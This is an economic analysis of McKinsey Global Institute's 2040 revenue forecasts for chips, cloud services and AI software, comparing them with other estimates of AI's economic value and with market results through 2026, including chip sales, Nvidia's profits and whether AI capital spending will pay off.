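MGI estimated chip revenue by starting with 2022 sales of $630 billion and projecting demand separately for each end market (the type of product that uses the chips, such as computers, phones or cars). These projections add up to $1.7 trillion to $2.4 trillion in 2040, or growth of 6 to 8 percent a year. At margins of 20 to 25 percent, profit would be $340 billion to $600 billion.

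For cloud services, MGI estimated their future share of external IT spending, which is the money organisations pay outside suppliers for information technology. A share of 19 percent gives revenue of about $1.6 trillion, and a share of 41 percent gives about $3.4 trillion. Both imply total external IT spending of roughly $8.3 trillion, so almost all the uncertainty in the cloud figure comes from how much computing organisations will move to rented servers.

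| Arena | Starting point of the estimate | Revenue in 2040 | Highest figure divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Sales in each end market | $1.7 trillion to $2.4 trillion | 1.4 |
| Cloud services | Share of external IT spending | $1.6 trillion to $3.4 trillion | 2.1 |
| AI software and services | Potential value to users | $1.5 trillion to $4.6 trillion | 3.0 |

The range is wider for forecasts that rely less on actual sales. A forecaster can compare a chip projection with decades of orders from computer and car makers, but AI software and services had almost no sales history in 2022. However, because the chip method projects from existing markets, it can miss a sudden increase in demand from a new kind of customer.

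The starting points also differ so much that the three results may not be consistent. Between MGI's low and high cases, AI revenue rises by $3 trillion, while revenue from all chips, including those for phones and cars, rises by $0.7 trillion. Both figures could be right if each chip does much more work by 2040. If efficiency improves more slowly, AI sales of $4.6 trillion would require more spending on chips than MGI's high case includes.

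### What the $48 trillion total contains

MGI's best-known figure is its forecast that the 18 arenas will together bring in $29 trillion to $48 trillion in revenue in 2040. E-commerce accounts for over 40 percent of that, and AI, cloud services and chips together account for about a fifth. In the high case, e-commerce brings in $20 trillion, and AI, cloud services and chips bring in about half as much. These three have grown quickly since 2022, adding $500 billion in revenue by MGI's estimate.

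Profit is distributed very differently from revenue, because an online shop passes most of its revenue on to the companies that make and deliver the goods. AI, cloud services and chips account for about a third or more of the projected profit. In the high case, AI earns $920 billion in profit, almost as much as the $1 trillion from e-commerce, on less than a quarter of the revenue. In the low case, chip companies earn $340 billion and AI companies only $230 billion. MGI's figures therefore don't show whether AI software or the chips it runs on will be more profitable.

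Adding the three revenue figures counts some money more than once. For example, if a cloud company buys chips for $20, an AI company pays the cloud company $50 to use them, and a customer pays the AI company $100, the three sellers report total revenue of $170, although the customer spent only $100. Economists avoid this by using value added, which is a company's revenue minus what it paid other companies for supplies. If the chip maker bought nothing from other companies, value added is $20 for the chip maker, $30 for the cloud company and $50 for the AI company, a total of $100.

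MGI uses value added to convert the arenas' revenue into a share of world GDP, which it expects to rise from 4 percent in 2022 to between 10 and 16 percent in 2040. This share is a sounder measure of the arenas' weight than the $48 trillion in revenue, because value added doesn't count sales between companies twice. The profit figures also avoid this double counting, because each company subtracts what it paid its suppliers before it reports a profit.

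The GDP conversion is also inconsistent, because it uses a 2040 world GDP of $168 trillion in both scenarios even though AI's potential value is $7.4 trillion higher in one than in the other. If that extra value appeared in GDP, the world economy would be about 4 percent larger in the high case, and the arenas' share would fall only slightly, from 16 to about 15 percent. MGI's scenarios therefore describe the arenas' share of an economy of fixed size and leave out the possibility that AI makes the economy grow faster.

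### Other estimates of AI's value

MGI's economic potential equals 9 to 14 percent of that $168 trillion. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu arrived at a much smaller number for the United States. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of the economy's tasks, that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, and that doing so would cut the cost of each by about 14 percent on average:

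0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise productivity by 0.66 percent and GDP by about 1 percent after ten years. Much of the gap between this estimate and MGI's comes from adoption, since Acemoglu excludes more than three quarters of the affected tasks as unprofitable to automate within the decade. Acemoglu also took the cost savings from early experiments with writing and customer service tools, and gave little weight to new products and scientific discoveries. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because AI can do far more than those tools could.

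Later estimates range widely. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in June 2025 that AI could raise annual productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, or about 4 to 14 percent over ten years. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated from a sample of conversations with its model Claude that existing models could raise annual productivity growth by 1.8 points, or about 20 percent over a decade. Anthropic sells AI, and its estimate assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years.

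These studies measure effects on national output or productivity, while MGI measures value to users, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, applying their percentages to MGI's world GDP for 2040, together with its capture rate, shows what each would mean for AI sales:

| Estimate | Gain in output over about ten years | AI revenue at a capture rate of 10 to 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1 percent | $0.2 trillion to $0.3 trillion |
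| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5 percent | $0.3 trillion to $0.5 trillion |
| OECD | 4 to 14 percent | $0.7 trillion to $4.7 trillion |
| Anthropic | 20 percent | $3.4 trillion to $6.7 trillion |

MGI's estimate of $1.5 trillion to $4.6 trillion is within the range of these results, so it is not extreme. But the highest of the 2025 estimates of AI's value is more than ten times the lowest, while MGI's highest figure for economic potential is only about 50% above its lowest. The capture rate has the largest effect on MGI's result partly because MGI treats the value of AI as much more certain than it is.

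## How the forecast compares with results through 2026

MGI checked its forecast in an update published in March 2026. It collected data on revenue, market cap and investment from 2022 to 2025 for 3,770 companies in 69 industries. Many of the companies had not yet reported full results for 2025, so MGI scaled up their partial results to estimate the full year.

All three arenas that concern AI directly grew faster than the upper end of their forecast:

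| Arena | Forecast growth per year, 2022 to 2040 | Actual growth per year, 2022 to 2025 | Growth per year still needed, 2025 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software and services | 17 to 25 percent | 55 percent | 11 to 19 percent |
| Cloud services | 12 to 17 percent | 18 percent | 11 to 16 percent |
| Semiconductors | 6 to 8 percent | 10 percent | 5 to 7 percent |

The last column applies the actual growth to the 2022 revenue used in the original forecast, which was $85 billion for AI, $630 billion for chips and roughly $210 billion for cloud services. By that calculation, the three industries added about $580 billion in revenue in three years, but the McKinsey Global Institute reports about $500 billion. The figures probably differ because the update covers only large companies, while the 2040 ranges describe whole markets. If the entire gap came from AI, the industry's 2022 revenue would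 have been about $55 billion, and it would still need to grow by 14 to 23 percent a year to reach its 2040 range. The growth rates are therefore safer to use than any dollar figure for AI revenue.

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body that collects sales figures from chip makers, provides an independent check on chip growth. It recorded sales of $574 billion in 2022. WSTS (2026) puts 2025 sales at $796 billion, so sales grew 11.5 percent a year, close to MGI's 10 percent.

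These results are a weaker test than they seem, because the forecast is measured from 2022 but MGI published it in October 2024. ChatGPT was almost two years old by then, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had already multiplied its sales. Only the last of the three years was still in the future, so results from 2025 and 2026 deserve more weight than the three-year averages.

### Slow industries and generous labels

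Looking back, MGI writes that its views were "if anything, conservative". That is fair for AI and chips, and the 18 arenas together grew by 11 percent a year, compared with 1 percent for other industries. But at least five of the 18 (robotics, batteries, modular construction, video games and nuclear fission) grew by 5 percent a year or less. Video game revenue rose by only 7 percent over the three years. MGI places video games among the industries in "earlier stages of growth", though the business is half a century old.

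MGI gives each arena a label showing where it stands within its 2040 scenarios. Eight are at the upper bound, five on the middle track and five at the lower bound. The labels don't always follow revenue:

| Arena | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | MGI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity drugs | 9 to 15 percent | 38 percent | Middle track |
| Space | 7 to 10 percent | 8 percent | Upper bound |
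| Robotics | 13 to 23 percent | 5 percent | Middle track |
| Batteries | 12 to 14 percent | 3 percent | Middle track |

The McKinsey Global Institute says it also considered growth in market cap, changes in technology, investment and how mature each industry is. Its reasons for individual industries are sensible. Demand for lithium-ion batteries more than doubled in volume, for example, but prices fell so far that revenue hardly grew. Makers of obesity drugs have cut prices by 25 to 40 percent and face more than 80 companies working on treatments, so their growth may slow.

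The labels are hard to test because MGI does not give fixed weights for combining these factors. Market cap is a particular problem because a high share price reflects investors' own forecast, so it can't confirm another forecast about the same industry.

Three slow years only modestly raise the growth rates needed to meet an 18-year forecast. To reach the bottom of its forecast range, the battery industry would now have to grow by 14 percent a year instead of 12, and robotics by 15 percent instead of 13. Both rates are possible, but MGI has little evidence so far that the faster growth has begun.

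In its update, MGI attributes about half of all revenue growth among large companies to the arenas. That is their share of the net increase, $1.4 trillion out of $3.1 trillion, after subtracting the $2.3 trillion that shrinking industries lost. Other growing industries added $4 trillion, so the arenas account for about a quarter of the revenue that growing industries gained. Travel and leisure, which narrowly missed MGI's list of past arenas, grew by 48 percent in three years, faster than semiconductors at 34 percent, though much of its growth was recovery from the pandemic.

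The other comparison is growth in market cap, which was 29 percent a year for the arenas and 8 percent for other industries. Technology shares fell sharply in 2022, so starting from that year makes the arenas' growth look faster. Their share of total market cap was 18 percent in 2020, 15 percent in 2022 and 26 percent in 2025, so about a quarter of the gain since 2022 reversed the earlier fall.

### Chip sales reach the 2040 range in 2026

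Developments in the chip market since the update have been far more dramatic than anything in it. In December 2025, WSTS (2025) expected sales of $975 billion for 2026. It raised its forecast to $1.51 trillion in June and later to about $1.66 trillion in *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026). The latest forecast is $1.8 trillion for 2026 and $2.6 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). By August, sales for 2026 had already passed $1 trillion, more than half of the latest forecast for the year.

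MGI expected chip revenue of $1.7 trillion to $2.4 trillion in 2040. Sales entered that range in 2026, 14 years early, and WSTS forecasts that they will exceed it in 2027. Growth of 2 percent a year from the 2026 level of $1.8 trillion would be enough to reach MGI's upper figure by 2040.

Inflation may weaken this comparison slightly. MGI's figure of $168 trillion for world GDP in 2040 implies growth of just under 3 percent a year from 2022, which looks like growth after inflation. If its revenue figures are also in 2022 prices, this year's chip sales are about $1.6 trillion in those prices, just below the range. Next year's would fall inside it.

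Sales may not stay this high. Memory chips, which store data for processors to work on, account for almost four fifths of this year's increase. EconoTimes reports that memory sales will rise by 345 percent, from $230 billion to just over $1 trillion. Sales of all other chips will grow by about 38 percent. A new memory factory takes years to build, so manufacturers can't have more than quadrupled their output in one year, and most of the increase in memory sales must come from higher prices.

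Memory prices have often collapsed after a shortage because manufacturers all expand at once. Memory sales fell by about a third in 2019 and by 29 percent in 2023. If they returned to their 2025 level while sales of other chips stayed at this year's level, total chip sales would be about $1 trillion a year. They would then have to grow by 4 to 6 percent a year to reach MGI's range for 2040, which is close to the growth rate MGI originally forecast.

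In August, the research firm Gartner (2026) made a lower estimate of $1.56 trillion for 2026, but it also attributes more than half of chip revenue to memory. It expects AI data centres to account for 36.5 percent of chip revenue that year, or about $570 billion, which is nearly as much as the entire chip industry sold in 2022. MGI projected from existing markets and missed this new demand. Even with much more recent data, WSTS underestimated sales only one year ahead by almost half.

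Profits have risen even faster than sales. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Four such quarters would total $261 billion in profit, about three quarters of the $340 billion that MGI projects for the whole chip industry in 2040 in its low case. Nvidia's figure is net income, which includes interest and investment gains that MGI's measure, NOPLAT, leaves out, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison meaningfully. Nvidia's profit margin was 56 percent, compared with the 20 to 25 percent MGI assumed for chips.

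### Who gained

MGI calls semiconductors, cloud services and AI software and services the "AI foundation". Their combined market cap rose by almost $11 trillion between 2022 and 2025, and chip companies received 69 percent of that:

| Arena | Rise in market cap, 2022 to 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $7.4 trillion | 69 percent |
| Cloud services | $1.8 trillion | 17 percent |
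| AI software and services | $1.6 trillion | 14 percent |

Nvidia alone accounts for about $4 trillion. At the end of 2025 it was worth more than all listed chip companies combined were in 2022. McKinsey's *The high-growth fields transforming the economy* reports that chips and digital advertising produced more than half of the rise across all 18 arenas. Most arenas therefore contributed little to the total.

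The gain in AI software and services depends largely on a few private companies. MGI's chart of the industry lists OpenAI at $500 billion, Anthropic at $350 billion and xAI at $200 billion. Their combined value equals about two thirds of the arena's increase. These valuations come from occasional investment rounds, in which a few investors set the price, rather than from daily trading. They also overlap with other companies' market caps. For example, Microsoft's share price reflects the value of its stake in OpenAI.

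Profits were even more concentrated in hardware than market cap was. MGI estimates economic profit, which is profit after the cost of capital, at each stage of the AI supply chain. Chip designers' economic profit rose from $69 billion in 2024 to $114 billion in 2025, chip manufacturers' from $21 billion to $38 billion, and memory makers' from $2 billion to $22 billion. Cloud companies earned a little over $50 billion. The companies that build the models were mostly losing money. The Information reported that OpenAI had revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $6.7 billion on research and development.

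Market shares also moved more in the arenas than elsewhere. The shuffle rate, which adds up all gains in market share within an industry, was 14 points for the arenas and 10 for other industries. The four-point gap is modest, and MGI warns that three years are too few for firm conclusions. MGI also cites how often AI developers overtake each other with better models as a sign of dynamism, but a lead in quality isn't the same as a gain in sales.

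Semiconductors have changed more than that average suggests. Nvidia's yearly revenue rose from $27 billion to more than $200 billion. If all of that revenue counted as chip sales, its share of the WSTS total would have risen from about 5 to 25 percent. The true gain is smaller because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and products containing other companies' memory chips. Even so, the industry's market shares are no longer settled, as they were during its fast growth between 2005 and 2020. The forecast of upheaval has therefore been more accurate for semiconductors than a projection from that period would have been.

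The upheaval has mostly favoured companies that were already large. MGI uses the term "omniscalers" for nine very large investors that earn revenue in at least three arenas, and in Forbes it gives Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Samsung as examples. In 2025 the nine generated more than $700 billion in cash from operations and invested more than $800 billion in research, buildings and equipment. Companies usually subtract research costs before they report operating cash flow, so these figures don't mean that the nine spent more than they earned. They have an advantage because they can use the same data centres, customer data and cash in several industries. Nvidia isn't an omniscaler, since nearly all its business is in chips, but it has still done extremely well in that single arena.

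American and Chinese companies account for about 90 percent of the arenas' market cap. American companies lead 14 of the 18 arenas in market cap but only 10 in revenue. McKinsey Global Institute researchers find that China is gaining ground, especially in revenue. If profits eventually follow sales, market cap overstates the American lead.

### Whether the investment will earn its cost

In the AI foundation, each extra dollar of yearly revenue came with about $22 of extra market cap, compared with $7 in digital arenas such as e-commerce and advertising. Investors expect much higher profits from AI later on. According to MGI, whether returns will match the money spent is "among the most consequential open questions in business".

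In March 2026, MGI expected seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC) to spend close to $1 trillion that year on research, buildings and equipment, up from $743 billion in 2025. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to $740 billion on buildings and equipment, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Adding research and the other three companies will probably bring the total above MGI's estimate.

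The profits of Nvidia and the memory makers come from this spending, so they can't show whether it pays off for the buyers. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, Nvidia records the revenue at once, but the cloud company has to earn the money back from its own customers over several years. The relevant evidence is how much people and businesses pay for cloud services and AI.

A rough calculation shows how much they would have to pay. Suppose companies invest $740 billion every year, the buildings and equipment last eight years on average, and capital costs 8 percent a year. Once spending has continued for eight years, $740 billion of equipment wears out annually. About $3 trillion is still tied up in the rest, at a yearly cost of $240 billion. If electricity, staff and other expenses take 40 percent of revenue, the companies need

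($740 billion + $240 billion) ÷ 0.6 = $1.6 trillion a year

before tax. If cloud and AI revenue grew steadily towards MGI's 2040 ranges, the two would together reach $1.4 trillion to $2.6 trillion in 2034. Spending at this level could therefore pay for itself if MGI is roughly right, but there is little to spare in its low case, especially as some money counts twice when AI companies pay cloud companies. The calculation is also sensitive to how long chips stay useful. With an average life of five years, the same yearly spending would keep less capital tied up, but it would also provide less computing power to sell.

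Bain & Company, another consulting firm, was more pessimistic in September 2025. It estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power they expected to use, and that they would fall $800 billion short. Investors also have less of a cushion than before, because Alphabet's and Meta's capital spending now exceeds the cash their businesses generate (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, October 2026).

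Strong customer demand supports the optimists' case. In the third quarter of 2025, sales rose by 20 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 34 percent at Google's and 40 percent at Microsoft's Azure, all above MGI's forecast for the industry. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company was selling new computing capacity as fast as it could install it. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in early 2026 and growing more than tenfold annually. But some of this demand depends on the cloud companies' own investments. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and both developers spend heavily on their investors' cloud services. Revenue from paying customers will eventually have to replace the investors' money.

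Strong demand doesn't guarantee good returns either. MGI's own update reports that revenue from electric vehicles grew by 18 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, the same rate as cloud services. The forecast was right about the industry's growth, but heavy investment and price competition pushed returns below the cost of capital for all but a handful of manufacturers.

AI developers could face the same problem if customers see little difference between their models. Cloud companies are in a stronger position because customers find it costly to move their data and programs elsewhere. Microsoft's cloud business still had a gross margin of about 69 percent in 2025, meaning it kept that share of its revenue after paying the direct costs of providing the service. Chip makers have the highest profits now but are also the most exposed if cloud companies begin to doubt the returns on their spending.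 Cloud companies can keep serving customers with the chips they have and stop ordering new ones, so chip sales could fall sharply even while the use of AI keeps growing.
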